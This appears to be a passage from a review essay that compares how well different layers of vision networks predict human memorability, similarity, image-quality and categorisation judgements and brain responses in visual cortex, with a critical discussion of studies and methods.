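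A better measure of memory is hits minus false alarms. In a linear regression, its coefficient is the coefficient for hits minus the coefficient for false alarms, provided both regressions cover the same objects, as they nearly do here. For pictures, this gives about 0.01 for layer 3, 0.19 for layer 6 and 0.15 for layer 8. Layer 6's coefficient is no longer negative, and layer 3 now contributes almost nothing.

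Hovhannisyan and colleagues dismissed response bias because the average bias was small. But the average could be near zero even if people tended to call some objects "old" and others "new" regardless of whether they had seen them. The coefficients are also modest evidence about depth in general, because all the visual and semantic predictors together explained 16% of the variance in hits for pictures.

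### Memorability in transformers and models of recognition

Newer networks don't give a uniform profile either. In *Correlates of Image Memorability in Vision Encoders*, Takmaz, Gatt and Dotlačil (2025) examined three 12-layer vision transformers. CLIP and SigLIP2 learn from images and captions, while DINOv2 learns from images alone. They used MemCat, a set of 10,000 images with memorability scores, and calculated a few statistics at each layer, such as the mean and maximum activation of the token that summarises the image.

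The correlations between activation and memorability followed no common pattern. In CLIP, the correlation for mean activation started moderately positive and shifted in the negative direction in later layers. In DINOv2, the largest absolute activation predicted memorability well, but its correlation fluctuated from layer to layer. Two other patterns were more consistent. Attention was spread more widely over memorable images, mostly in later layers, and their patches were less alike from the middle layers onwards. A regression on these measures at layer 10 of DINOv2 explained 23.8% of the variance in memorability.

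That figure is less impressive given how well a picture's category predicts its memorability. MemCat has five categories, with mean memorability ranging from 0.526 for landscapes to 0.802 for food. If the categories are equally large, the published means and standard deviations imply that category alone explains about 44% of the variance. Landscapes also had the most uniform patches. A measure can therefore track memorability just by separating landscapes from everything else, and late layers separate categories well. Studies of depth and memorability should report results within categories as well as across them.

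Takmaz and colleagues had more success with a measure of how hard an image is to compress. They trained small networks to compress the final features of CLIP or SigLIP2 to 100 numbers and then reconstruct them. The reconstruction error correlated with memorability at up to 0.58, so images whose features were harder to reconstruct tended to be easier to remember. The correlation was only 0.26 with DINOv2's features. The study used only final features, so it didn't test earlier depths, but its results show how much a layer's correlation with memorability can depend on the quantity computed from it.

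Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found a more regular profile when they modelled recognition itself in *A Computational Model of Continuous Recognition Memory for Natural Images*. Their model represents each picture as a cloud of points in an eight-dimensional space. The memory of a picture drifts over time, and the model outputs "seen" when the current picture is close enough to any stored one. To compare levels of processing, they built the space from a model of contrast in the retina, from each of four successive areas of the network CORnet-S, and from CLIP.

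They tested the model on four datasets, including MemCat. On all four, it predicted people's individual responses better with each step from the contrast model to the last area of CORnet-S, and best with CLIP. CORnet-S is a shallow recurrent network built to resemble the visual cortex. CLIP differs from it in training as well as in level, so the improvement at the last step can't be attributed to depth alone. Every version of the model also took its measure of response strength from the last area of CORnet-S, so even the versions with early features had some late information. This may have made the gap between early and late features look smaller than it is.

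Takmaz and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both used MemCat, so the images can't explain why one study found an irregular profile and the other a steady improvement. The difference in method is a more likely reason. A mean activation measures how strongly a layer responds to one picture, while Zhao and colleagues' space captures which pictures a person might confuse with one another, which is what recognition depends on.

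The relationship between distinctiveness and memorability depends on the set of images. Zhao and colleagues measured distinctiveness by how little a picture resembles its 300 nearest neighbours. More distinctive pictures had higher hit rates in a set of photographs of materials, but lower ones in MemCat and in a set of natural scenes. This may be because photographs of materials are much alike, so an unusual one is harder to confuse with the rest, whereas in a varied collection the subject of the picture may matter more.

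Zhao and colleagues also tested ResMem, a memorability predictor built on a 152-layer ResNet. After further training on MemCat's scores, its predictions correlated with the memorability of new images at 0.79, compared with 0.53 for their own model. A ResNet can evidently support good predictions of memorability. But ResMem was trained on memorability scores and gives a single prediction at the end, so its results don't show which stage of a frozen ResNet trained on object recognition would best predict memorability.

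## Similarity, image quality and rapid categorisation

Beauty and memorability scores describe one picture at a time. People can also judge how alike two pictures are, how badly a copy is damaged, or whether a briefly flashed photograph contains an animal. The network depth that best predicts their responses differs between these tasks, and sometimes between two versions of the same task.

### Judging which objects are alike

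In *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Outperform Feature-Based But Not Categorical Models* (2017), Jozwik, Kriegeskorte and colleagues asked 16 people to arrange pictures of 92 objects on a screen, with similar objects close together. Participants could choose which properties to compare, and 15 of the 16 later reported sorting by category. For each of the 4,186 pairs of objects, the researchers used the average distance on the screen as the measure of dissimilarity.

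The researchers then predicted these dissimilarities from each layer of AlexNet and VGG-16, two plain networks trained on ImageNet. Their readout is a weighted version of representational similarity analysis:

$$\hat{D}_{ij} = b + \sum_c w_c \lVert h_c(i) - h_c(j) \rVert^2, \qquad w_c \geq 0$$

Here $h_c(i)$ is the response of channel $c$ to image $i$, and $w_c$ is that channel's weight. They fitted the weights to 84 images and predicted the distances among the other eight, repeating this until they had a prediction for every pair.

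In both networks, the last layer, which holds the scores for the 1,000 ImageNet categories, predicted the judgements better than any earlier layer and explained most of the explainable variance. Its counterpart in a ResNet is the classifier, which a depth profile ending at stage 4 would leave out.

The last layer's lead over the two layers before it may partly reflect overfitting in those two layers. Each has 4,096 weights to fit, one per unit, but the 84 images provide only 3,486 pairs. In VGG-16, fitting the weights improved the last layer but neither of the two before it. Overfitting is a poor explanation for the last layer's lead over the convolutional layers, which had at most 512 weights.

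Other participants had listed each object's categories and visible features, such as "animal" and "eye". A model built from 114 category dimensions did better than every layer of both networks, and adding the last layer to it brought no significant improvement. Broad categories were useful, but narrow ones such as "great dane" were not. This may explain why the networks did worse, since a network can learn to tell 1,000 fairly narrow categories apart without grouping all animals together.

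The choice of pictures also favoured categories as predictors. The 92 objects included people, animals, fruit and tools, all cut out and placed on a grey background. If all 92 had been chairs, the label "chair" would have been useless as a predictor, and people would have had to compare shapes and colours.

Later work therefore measures coarse and fine similarity separately. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) does this for recent vision models and reports that they generally agree with people less on coarse judgements, which depend on meaning, than on fine visual ones.

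### A perceptual distance from several depths

Fine similarity matters to engineers who need to know whether a compressed or repaired picture looks like the original. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) collected 484,000 judgements of small image patches. In the main task, people saw a patch and two damaged copies and chose the copy closer to the original. The patches were 64×64 pixels, partly to limit the influence of what the picture showed.

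To compute the distance between a patch and a copy, the researchers pass both through a frozen network and record the feature maps at several layers. At each position, they scale the list of channel values to length one. They then subtract one list from the other, multiply each channel's difference by a weight, and add up the squares. Finally, they average over positions and sum over layers:

$$\text{distance} = \sum_{l} \frac{1}{N_l} \sum_{p=1}^{N_l} \sum_{c} \left[ a_{l,c} \, (u_{l,p,c} - v_{l,p,c}) \right]^2$$

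Here $u_{l,p,c}$ is the original's scaled value at layer $l$, position $p$ and channel $c$, $v_{l,p,c}$ is the copy's, $N_l$ is the number of positions in the layer's map, and $a_{l,c}$ is the channel's weight.

Suppose a layer has two channels and one position, with values (3, 4) for the original and (4, 3) for the copy. Scaling gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), so with weights of 1 the distance is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. A copy with values (6, 8) would have a distance of zero, because scaling removes the overall strength of the response.

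A metric's score is the average share of people who agree with its choice. If four of five people prefer one copy, a metric that picks that copy scores 80%. A person would average only 68% on that example, because $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. Over the whole test, people averaged 73.9%, AlexNet 68.9% and VGG 67.0%. A plain comparison of pixel values scored 63.2%, and a network with random weights 64.3%.

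These scores give every channel a weight of 1. Zhang and colleagues also fitted non-negative weights to the human judgements. In AlexNet, the share of channels with a weight of zero fell steadily with depth, from 79.7% in the first convolutional layer to 27.7% in the fifth. The fitted metric therefore used about 13 of 64 channels in the first layer and 185 of 256 in the fifth.

The fitted weights are weak evidence that later layers matter more for fine similarity. They raised AlexNet's score by only 0.9 points, to 69.8%, so the judgements give little reason to prefer them to equal weights. A channel can also get a weight of zero because another channel responds to the same features.

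### How the kind of damage moves the peak

Testing each layer alone is more direct. Kazmierczak, Franchi and colleagues (2022) did this on the same judgements in *A study of deep perceptual metrics for image quality assessment*, using AlexNet, whose five blocks are each a single convolutional layer. The table shows the percentage agreement with people.

| Source of the damage | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 |
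|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional (noise, blur, shifts, compression) | 59.2 | 69.4 | 72.0 | 72.9 | 73.3 |
| Neural networks | 81.7 | 82.9 | 82.9 | 82.8 | 82.0 |
| Enlarging small images | 65.9 | 71.6 | 71.6 | 71.2 | 70.6 |
| Removing blur from video | 59.1 | 60.9 | 60.7 | 60.4 | 60.1 |
| Adding colour to grey images | 62.8 | 64.7 | 64.4 | 63.9 | 63.9 |
| Inventing frames between video frames | 57.2 | 62.0 | 62.7 | 62.7 | 62.7 |
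| Average | 64.3 | 68.6 | 69.1 | 69.0 | 68.8 |

The average profile is nearly flat after the first block, and block 3 alone did as well as all five combined (68.95%). Only the traditional distortions show a substantial gain after block 2. These include small shifts and warps, which change many pixels but may matter little to a viewer. Later features cover larger regions and have passed through more pooling, so they probably change less when an image shifts slightly.

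Kazmierczak and colleagues also tested ResNets, using several depths together. ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 scored 67.3%, 66.9% and 66.8%, so deeper networks had no advantage.

An untrained ResNet-50 scored 64.0%, only about three points below the trained one. Training raised agreement on traditional distortions from 58.5% to 70.7% but lowered it on added colour from 63.0% to 60.1%. Learning to recognise objects may have made the features less sensitive to colour errors that people notice.

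### Which ResNet stage to use

Pihlgren, Nikolaidou and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Performance Analysis of Deep Perceptual Loss Networks*, compared 14 ImageNet networks at four depths each. They found that the choice of layer mattered at least as much as the choice of network. In the ResNets, they took features from just after the first ReLU, in the stem, and from the ends of stages 1, 2 and 4. They skipped stage 3, so they could not have found a peak there.

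The table shows the best of these four points for three tasks. ResNeXt-50 is a ResNet whose blocks split their convolutions into parallel groups.

| Network | Which copy is closer? | Do two patches look the same? | Training a network to enlarge images 8× |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Stage 4 | Stage 4 | Stem |
| ResNet-50 | Stage 1 | Stage 4 | Stem |
| ResNeXt-50 | Stage 4 | Stage 4 | Stem |

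ResNet-50's best depth moved from one end of the network to the other when the question changed, but the images changed too. The same-or-different test contains only traditional and network-made damage, while the other test also includes the output of real image-processing software. Since AlexNet's best block depends on the kind of damage, the change in images could explain the move as well as the change in question does.

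The last column concerns perceptual loss, a feature distance that another network learns to reduce. Twelve of the 14 networks did best at their earliest reading point for 8× enlargement. This is weak evidence about human vision, because Pihlgren and colleagues scored the enlarged images with formulas rather than people. In the experiment they adapted, perceptual loss had scored below a rival method on such formulas but far above it when people judged the results.

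In *Analysis of Deep Image Quality Models*, Hernández-Cámara, Vila-Tomas and colleagues (2023) measured the distance between a network's responses to an original image and a damaged copy at several layers. They correlated these distances with people's ratings of the damage, using about 6,000 pairs from two collections. In AlexNet and VGG-16, the correlation rose with depth, then fell in the last two layers. In ResNet-50, it showed no clear pattern and was generally lower. They suggest that image-quality metrics should avoid networks with skip connections.

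The comparison can't isolate the effect of skip connections, because ResNet-50 also uses batch normalisation, which AlexNet and VGG-16 lack. Pihlgren and colleagues found that a VGG-16 with batch normalisation did worse than the version without it on three of their four benchmarks, though they caution that the two versions were also trained differently. An irregular ResNet profile could also result from where the activations were read, if the profile mixes convolution outputs with block outputs.

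An unfitted distance also depends on how many of a layer's channels are irrelevant to the judgement. Tariq, Tursun and colleagues (2020), in *Why Are Deep Representations Good Perceptual Quality Features?*, showed networks striped patterns and ranked the channels in a layer by how strongly their responses changed with stripe width, especially at widths to which human vision is sensitive, and by how selective they were for stripe orientation. High-ranking channels agreed better with people's quality judgements than low-ranking channels from the same layer, including in a ResNet-18. A layer can therefore score poorly as a whole and still contain a group of channels that predicts people's judgements well.

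### Rating quality without the original

People can also rate a photograph's quality without seeing an undamaged version. In *Life-IQA*, Tang, Zhen and colleagues (2025) tested the four stages of ResNet-50 and five other pretrained networks on LIVEC, a collection of photographs with naturally occurring flaws. At each stage, they averaged each channel over all positions and used linear regression to predict the quality ratings from these averages. Stages 3 and 4 predicted the ratings much better than stages 1 and 2 in all six networks.

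This is close to the standard stage-by-stage probe. Averaging the features favoured ResNet-50's later stages, as it usually does, because they had more predictors and lost less detail about location.

A picture's subject could contribute to the late advantage. It can influence how people rate a single photograph, but it is the same in both images when they compare two copies of one picture. In *Towards a Semantic Perceptual Image Metric*, Chinen, Ballé and colleagues (2018) found that the subject can matter even when the original is available. They fitted a VGG-16 metric to judgements from people given very little instruction, and the metric responded strongly to damage on faces and text.

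Subject matter is probably not the whole explanation. Tang, Zhen and colleagues also plotted artificially damaged images in two dimensions according to their features. The types of damage overlapped at stage 1 and formed separate clusters at stage 4, so late features carry information about the damage itself.

In newer models that take images and answer in words, a probe and the model's own answer can give different quality scores. *Lost in Read-out* (2026) compared the two in five such models. On one set of photographs, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores ranged from 0.67 to 0.86 across 12 prompts. Compared with the probe's scores, the answers favoured colourful pictures more and sharp pictures less, although colourfulness was unrelated to people's ratings of those photographs.

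### Spotting an animal in a flash

Eberhardt, Cader and Serre (2016), in *How Deep is the Feature Analysis underlying Rapid Visual Categorization?*, measured accuracy separately from agreement with people. Their 281 participants saw grey photographs for 50 milliseconds each and had half a second to press a key for "animal" or "no animal". The main experiment used 1,800 images and 204 of the participants. The others took part in a control experiment with 300 more images.

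For each layer of AlexNet, VGG16 and VGG19, the researchers trained a linear classifier on 80,000 other images to make the same decision. They then gave every test image a confidence score, which can be written as

$$s_i = t_i \, \frac{w \cdot h_i + b}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

where $h_i$ contains the image's features and $t_i$ is 1 for an animal and −1 otherwise. The score is the image's distance from the boundary between the two answers, and it is negative if the classifier is wrong. The human score for an image is the share of people who answered correctly. A high rank correlation between the two means that the same images are easy or hard for both.

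Accuracy rose almost in a straight line with depth. The top layer of VGG16 reached 95.0%, or 97.0% after further training on the task, while people averaged 77.4%. Agreement with people peaked earlier and began to fall about 70% of the way through each network. In the further-trained VGG16, it peaked at conv5_2, the twelfth of 16 layers, with a correlation of 0.383. Two resampled groups of people correlated at 0.74, so even the best layer missed much of what made an image hard for people.

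Eberhardt and colleagues suggest that people rely on features of intermediate complexity when they must decide quickly. However, conv5_2 is the second-to-last convolutional layer in VGG16, so "intermediate" here still means fairly late.

Another explanation is that the brief flash limits people's performance before they use complex features. The network did better than people on camouflaged animals and on long, thin ones such as snakes. A viewer could miss a snake in 50 milliseconds, while the network processes every pixel of a clear image. Its late layers might then disagree with people because they succeed on images that people barely saw. Researchers could test this by blurring the network's input until its accuracy fell to 77% and checking whether the peak stayed in the same place.

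The control experiment is inconclusive. Raising the response limit from 500 to 1,000 milliseconds increased people's accuracy from 74% to 84%, and agreement rose slightly for both middle and late layers. If extra time allowed people to use more complex features, agreement should have risen more for the late layers. But the experiment varied only the time people had to answer, so they may have had more time to decide without seeing any more of the image.

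### Judging how thick a liquid is

Viscosity, a liquid's thickness, is a physical property that doesn't depend on recognising an object. Van Assen, Nishida and Fleming (2020), in *Visual perception of liquids*, trained a small network to estimate it from 100,000 simulated clips of liquids pouring, splashing and being stirred. The network has three convolutional layers and one fully connected layer before its output. Sixteen people rated the viscosity of 800 other clips on a scale matched to the simulation's 16 steps.

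Linear probes at each layer then predicted the human ratings. At the second layer, the typical error was 2.57 steps, 12% more than the full network's 2.30. The third layer did as well as the fourth. The probes therefore predicted the ratings best from the later half of the network, although the task involved no object categories.

Simple measures of motion, colour, contrast and spatial structure together explained only 2% of the variation in how similar the clips were in perceived viscosity. An earlier study, *Visual Features in the Perception of Liquids*, had predicted perceived viscosity from a few fairly simple cues, but it did not establish how to get from raw images to a prediction. The network's first layers may perform part of that conversion.

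The late result is partly due to the design. The network learned to output viscosity, so viscosity should be easy to read from its last layers. The researchers also tuned its settings to match human ratings, and chose the network that matched them best out of 100 training runs. Real liquids complicate this further, because people's judgements of their viscosity also depend on optical properties, as *Both optical and rheological properties contribute to viscosity judgements* reports.

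As in the animal task, greater accuracy did not always mean closer agreement with people. After about 30 passes through the training clips, the network's estimates of true viscosity kept improving slightly, but its predictions of human ratings got worse.

### Does the best depth follow object identity?

The best depth may depend on how much a task requires people to recognise what is in the picture, which would explain these differences. Object similarity fits this explanation, because the category scores predicted it best. AlexNet's results for added colour and removed blur also fit, because block 2 did best, though only by a fraction of a point over block 3.

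The animal task doesn't fit. It is directly about identity, yet agreement with people fell over the last quarter or so of the network. The liquids don't fit either, because the later layers still did best even though identity is irrelevant to viscosity. The traditional distortions are also an exception, since AlexNet's last block agreed best with people about patches too small to show much of an object.

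A better explanation of the liquid results is that late layers predict human responses best when the human task resembles the one the network learned. This also explains the object similarity results, but it fails for the animal results, because telling animals from other things is close to what the network learns from ImageNet. The late layers were the most accurate at that task, but the images that were hardest for them to classify were not the same as those that were hardest for people. Neither explanation predicts which mistakes people will make.

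The studies also differ in their networks, images and readouts, and any of these could change which stage predicts responses best. A fairer test would use one ResNet, one set of photographs and the same kind of probe at every stage. Separate groups of people could rate the photographs for sharpness, judge their similarity, or look for animals in them when they are briefly flashed. If the best stage still differed between tasks, the cause would have to lie in people's responses.

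## Brain responses and the order of the layers

A rating or a key press comes after the brain has done most of its processing of a picture. Brain recordings capture responses at several stages of this processing, so researchers can compare the sequence of areas in visual cortex with the sequence of layers in a network. The usual claim is that early layers best predict responses in early areas and late layers best predict responses in later areas.

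Cells in V1, the first cortical area to process vision, respond to simple features, such as edges, in small parts of the view. The ventral stream is a chain of areas that runs from V1 through V2 and V4 to inferotemporal cortex (IT).

The claim that network layers correspond to visual areas can mean three things. Rank order means that later layers best predict later areas. Absolute depth means that the first few layers of any network best predict V1 and the last few best predict IT. One-to-one matching means that each area performs the same function as a particular group of layers. If layer 44 of a ResNet-50 best predicted V1 and layer 50 best predicted IT, rank order would hold but absolute depth would not.

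### Evidence for a matching order

Most of the evidence comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen in thousands of small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. In *Deep Residual Network Predicts Cortical Representation and Organization of Visual Features*, Wen, Shi and colleagues (2018) scanned three people as they watched films. For each voxel, they fitted a linear model that predicted the response from features in all layers of a 50-layer ResNet, then tested it on films they had not used for fitting. The correlation between predicted and measured responses averaged 0.43, 0.36 and 0.37 in the three people. The models did about as well in V1, V2 and V3 as in later areas that respond strongly to faces or places. The layer that explained the most was a low one in V1 and gradually higher in later areas.

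Wen and colleagues then used the fitted models, instead of a scanner, to predict the brain's response to 64,000 pictures from 80 categories. The categories fell into three groups: living things, other objects, and scenes. To find which layers produced this grouping, they set the features of every layer but one to zero and repeated the prediction. The grouping was clearest at layer 31. Counting one convolution in the stem and three in each block, this layer is at the end of the third block of stage 3, and a profile with four reading points would miss it. The exact layer is uncertain because a model fitted to all layers at once divides the weight between layers with similar features.

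Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Visual Encoding Model Based on Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, probed ResNet-50 separately at 18 depths: the first convolution, all sixteen block outputs and the final average. Five people had viewed 1,250 photographs in a scanner, 1,200 for fitting and 50 for testing. The researchers reduced the features at each depth to 1,249 principal components, the most that 1,250 photographs can have, so every depth had the same number of predictors. Prediction accuracy rose with depth and then fell in V1 to V3, but kept rising in later areas.

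Li and colleagues also compared two ResNet-50s, one trained on category labels and the other by self-supervision, without labels. The table shows at what depth each network best predicted responses in V1 to V3 for one of the five people.

| Training | Best reading points for V1 to V3 | Location in ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Category labels | 2 to 10 | First block of stage 1 to second block of stage 3 |
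| No labels | 10 to 16 | Second block of stage 3 to second block of stage 4 |

The architecture, pictures and brains were the same for both networks, so the difference in training must have caused the shift. With only 50 test photographs, a correlation of 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.11, so a single voxel's best layer is uncertain. But the best layers for voxels from all five people shifted in the same direction. In both networks, later layers contributed more to predictions of later brain areas than to predictions of V1 to V3, so the areas kept their order even though the absolute depths changed a lot.

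Vision transformers show a similar gradient. In *Shared Representations in Brains and Models Reveal a Two-Route Cortical Organization*, Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla (2025) used the Natural Scenes Dataset, in which eight people viewed thousands of photographs in a high-resolution scanner. They compared each brain area with each transformer layer using representational similarity analysis (RSA). V1 to V4 matched the shallowest layers best. A region on the side of the brain, near areas that respond to bodies and movement, matched the deepest layers best. Scene-selective areas on the underside of the brain matched a broad range of depths about equally well.

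That last result is hard to reconcile with one-to-one matching, because no single depth corresponds to the scene areas. Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla describe two routes through the cortex, one for the layout of a scene and one for people and animals, whereas the layers of a network form a single sequence. They also use the depth that best predicts each area to infer which way information flows between areas. This inference assumes that depth tracks the order of processing, so it can't be used as evidence for that assumption.

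Electrical recordings at the scalp (EEG) can test the order of brain responses in time. Karapetian, Lenders and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the temporal dynamics and modeling of mid-level feature representations in humans*, rendered 1,440 scenes with a game engine, which gave them exact values for properties such as the distance and lighting of every surface. They used seven features to predict the EEG at each moment after a scene appeared. Edges predicted it best at about 90 milliseconds, and the action in the scene did so at about 410. The predictions from the five mid-level features, including distance, lighting and body position, mostly peaked between 100 and 250 milliseconds.

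The researchers then predicted the eight block outputs of a ResNet-18 from the same seven features. This reverses the usual probe, which predicts the feature from the network. For still images, the order of the blocks each feature predicted best had a nonsignificant rank correlation of 0.64 with the order of the features' EEG peaks. For short videos, shown to a version of the network that also processes time, the correlation was a significant 0.88. With only seven features, the gap between the two correlations could easily be due to chance. Edges peaked first in the brain but among the intermediate features in both networks, and the order of the features changed with the training task and the image resolution. The study therefore gives the claim only partial support.

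### A late match for V1

The clearest conflict with absolute depth comes from Zeman, Ritchie and colleagues (2020), in *Orthogonal Representations of Object Shape and Category in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. They used two sets of grey pictures in which an object's shape gave no clue to its category. One set combined six categories, such as animals and tools, with nine types of shape. They scanned people viewing the pictures and used RSA, without fitting any weights, to compare each layer with V1 and with the back and front halves of ventral temporal cortex, a late part of the ventral stream.

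| Network | Layers | Best layer for V1 | Best layer for the back half | Best layer for the front half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet, a version of AlexNet | 8 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| VGG-19 | 19 | 13 | 15 | 19 |
| ResNet-50 | 50 | 44 to 47 | 47 to 49 | last |

The layer that best predicts V1 responses is 38% of the way through CaffeNet, 68% through VGG-19 and about 90% through ResNet-50. In a fourth network, GoogLeNet, prediction of V1 peaked at several layers. Still, in all four networks and with both sets of pictures, prediction peaked earlier for V1 than for the front half of ventral temporal cortex. These eight results are not independent, because all four networks were compared with the same two sets of brain recordings.

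Layers 44 to 47 of ResNet-50 belong to stage 4, where the theoretical receptive field is wider than the whole image. V1 cells respond to small patches, so V1 and these layers can't be doing the same computation, but they can still arrange a set of pictures in a similar way. The V1 responses followed the objects' shapes much more than their categories, and ResNet-50's last layer still correlated with people's judgements of shape at 0.50 for one set and 0.32 for the other. Objects on a blank background may make this agreement easy, because the outline alone separates many of them. However, shape doesn't fully explain the match with V1, because much of it remained when Zeman and colleagues statistically removed shape.

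The choice of layers may also have affected which depth of ResNet-50 matched V1 best. Zeman and colleagues show results only for its 3×3 convolutions, and the block outputs might match V1 best at a different depth. This can't explain the late match in VGG-19, which has no skip connections. They also point out that CaffeNet reached a similar correlation with V1 by its third layer, so they question what the extra layers of deeper networks add to an explanation of V1.

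### The path of ResNet-50 through representational space

Doubts about ResNets as models of the brain go back to 2017, when Storrs, Mehrer and colleagues compared four networks with human IT in *Architecture matters*. They had scanned 24 people viewing 62 colour pictures of faces, objects and places. The 22-layer GoogLeNet matched IT best, and ResNet-50, the deepest of the four and a very accurate classifier, did substantially worse. Earlier work with shallower networks had suggested the opposite pattern, with deeper and more accurate networks explaining IT better.

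The researchers also plotted each network's path from its first layer to its last. They used multidimensional scaling to place each layer as a point on a flat map, so that layers with similar lists of RSA dissimilarities lie close together. AlexNet and VGG-16 followed similar paths, but ResNet-50 took "a different and much less smooth path".

Skip connections are unlikely to explain the rough path if the points are block outputs, because they should make it smoother. A zigzag is more likely if the points also include convolutions inside the blocks, whose features Kornblith and colleagues found to be unlike the block outputs. Showing the distances on a two-dimensional map also distorts them. The rough path is therefore weak evidence that ResNet-50 processes pictures in an unusual order.

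*Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well* (Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up study, changed the conclusion about how well ResNet-50 matches IT. The researchers tested nine networks, including ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, on fMRI data from 24 people who viewed 62 images. For the ResNets, they used activations from the first convolution, the block outputs and the final classification layer. They suspected that networks might have the right features in the wrong proportions, which ordinary RSA does not adjust.

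To correct the proportions, they ran 3,020 other photographs through each network and found the 100 principal components that explained the most variance in each layer. Each component gave its own set of dissimilarities between the 62 pictures. They then chose non-negative weights for the components so that the weighted sum matched IT as closely as possible, and combined the layers in the same way. They tested every fitted model on pictures and people left out of the fitting.

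| Network | Explainable variance in IT without fitting the components | After fitting the components |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 12% | 21% |
| Trained | about 20% | 48% |

The percentages are averages over the nine networks, with the layers combined. After fitting, the trained networks differed from one another no more than people did. ResNet-50's poor showing in 2017 therefore seems to have come mostly from the proportions of its features, not from a lack of useful ones. In V1, the fitted ResNet-50 did not differ significantly from the lower noise ceiling, which is how well other people's brains predict a person's responses, but in IT only GoogLeNet, DenseNet and MobileNet reached that level.

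Fitting also changed the order of the areas. Without it, the best depth averaged 59% of the way through the network for V1 and 56% for IT, so the expected order, with V1 before IT, did not appear. With fitting, the best depth was 48% for V1 and 70% for IT, a significant difference. Fitting alone could not have created this order, because the test pictures and people were new. More plausibly, every layer mixes simple and complex features, and the order appears once the readout can emphasise the features an area shares with the layer.

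Trained networks matched inferior temporal cortex best between half and three-quarters of the way through, whereas untrained networks matched it about equally well at every depth. The larger receptive fields and additional processing steps of deeper layers are therefore not enough to produce the peak.

Two of these results differ from those of Zeman and colleagues, who saw the rank order without fitting and found that the last layer best matched the front half of ventral temporal cortex. In most of the networks that Storrs and colleagues tested, the match with IT dropped sharply towards the output. The pictures may explain the difference, because Zeman and colleagues designed theirs to separate category from shape, which should favour layers that group pictures by category. IT as defined by Storrs and colleagues also covers more of the cortex. Which ResNet layer best matches an area can evidently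 depend on both the pictures and how the area is defined.

The layer that best matches a brain area may still match it poorly. *Evaluation of the Hierarchical Correspondence*, a review by Pham, Matsui and Chikazoe (2023), describes a comparison of 14 networks by Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam. Lower layers of several networks fully captured the way early visual areas arrange pictures, but no layer of any network did so for the later areas' responses to real-world objects. A finding that late layers match late areas may therefore mean only that the other layers match them even less well.

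### Network design and the brain hierarchy score

The brain hierarchy score, introduced in 2021, measures how closely the order of a network's layers follows the order of the brain's visual areas. It uses predictions of brain activity from network features and of network features from brain activity. Across 29 pretrained networks of various designs, the score fell as performance at recognising images rose.

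Newer networks are usually more accurate, deeper and more branched than older ones, so this correlation alone can't identify the cause. Experiments that altered the networks' architectures pointed to two properties that support a brain-like order: a single path from input to output, and broad spatial integration (units combining information from large parts of the image).

Skip connections give ResNets multiple paths from input to output, and they could keep features that resemble V1 available for many blocks. This could blur the match between the order of the layers and the order of the visual areas. If V1 were almost equally predictable from all of those blocks, small amounts of noise would determine which block predicted it best.

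A network can predict brain activity well even if the order of its layers poorly matches the order of brain areas. In every area where Wen and colleagues compared the two, their ResNet predicted brain activity better than AlexNet did, although AlexNet has a single path, a design that tends to get a higher brain hierarchy score. Researchers who want accurate predictions could reasonably choose a different network from those who want a model of the sequence of areas.

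### Feeding brain activity into a network

Brain activity and network features can vary together without serving the same function. *Reassessing hierarchical correspondences between brain and deep networks through direct interface* (Sexton and Love, 2022) therefore proposes a stricter test. If V4 corresponds to a middle layer, replacing that layer's features with V4 activity from a monkey looking at a car should make the network output "car", even without an image as input.

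An ordinary encoding model predicts brain activity from features. Sexton and Love fitted a linear map in the opposite direction and passed the result through the rest of the network:

$$\hat{h}_k = Wv, \qquad \text{answer} = g_k(\hat{h}_k)$$

Here $v$ is the activity of a brain area, $W$ is the fitted map, $\hat{h}_k$ is the estimated features at layer $k$, and $g_k$ is all the layers after $k$. The researchers fitted $W$ on one set of pictures and tested it on the brain's responses to different pictures. The network was VGG-16, which has no skip connections. In a ResNet, the estimated features would have to replace the output of a whole block. If they replaced the output of a convolution inside the block, the original image's features would still pass through the skip connection.

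In two human fMRI datasets, activity from every brain area, even V1, drove the network best when Sexton and Love fed it into a late layer. In recordings from macaque monkeys, where they compared the network's full set of output probabilities with those for the real image, activity from V4 and IT also did best in late layers. When they analysed the same monkey data with a standard method, they found the familiar pattern of early areas matching early layers and late areas matching late layers, so the different result came from the change of test.

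The first convolution of VGG-16 produces more than three million values per image, and an fMRI recording of V1 has far fewer voxels. The map might fail at an early layer only because the scanner misses the fine detail that this layer needs, and a late layer needs less. Sexton and Love reply that any claim of correspondence requires data good enough to drive the network. They also show that later layers remove added noise instead of amplifying it, and that early layers do well in the test when the input comes from images instead of brains. These results answer the concern that the method always favours late layers, but fMRI may still miss the detail that early layers need. The failure at early layers is therefore weak evidence that V1 differs from them, while the success at late layers is stronger evidence that V1 recordings contain information about object category.

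Late-layer information could reach V1 as feedback from later areas. Sexton and Love tested this on V4 and IT, where the monkey recordings could be divided into steps of 10 milliseconds. For overall activity, V4 began to predict what IT would do next before IT began to predict V4. The order was reversed for the information that lets the network recognise the object. An fMRI response builds up over several seconds, so it mixes the first wave of activity with any feedback. V1 could therefore behave like an early layer at first and still carry late-layer information in the scan.

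### Networks trained on brain activity

Another challenge is that networks trained to recognise objects might impose their own order on the brain data. To test this, researchers used the Natural Scenes Dataset to train networks directly to predict activity in V1 to V4. A network trained on all four areas together predicted most voxels better than AlexNet did, and its layers showed the expected order. The share of the prediction that depended on its lower half fell from about 60% for V1 to about 30% for V4.

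The order disappeared when four separate networks of the same design each learned to predict a different area. The lower half's share was now about 75% for V1, V2 and V3, and above 90% for V4. The separate networks were at least as accurate overall, and for V4 they did better in 68% of voxels. Learning from V1 activity as well did not improve predictions for V4, as it should have if an accurate model of V4 had to build V1-like features first.

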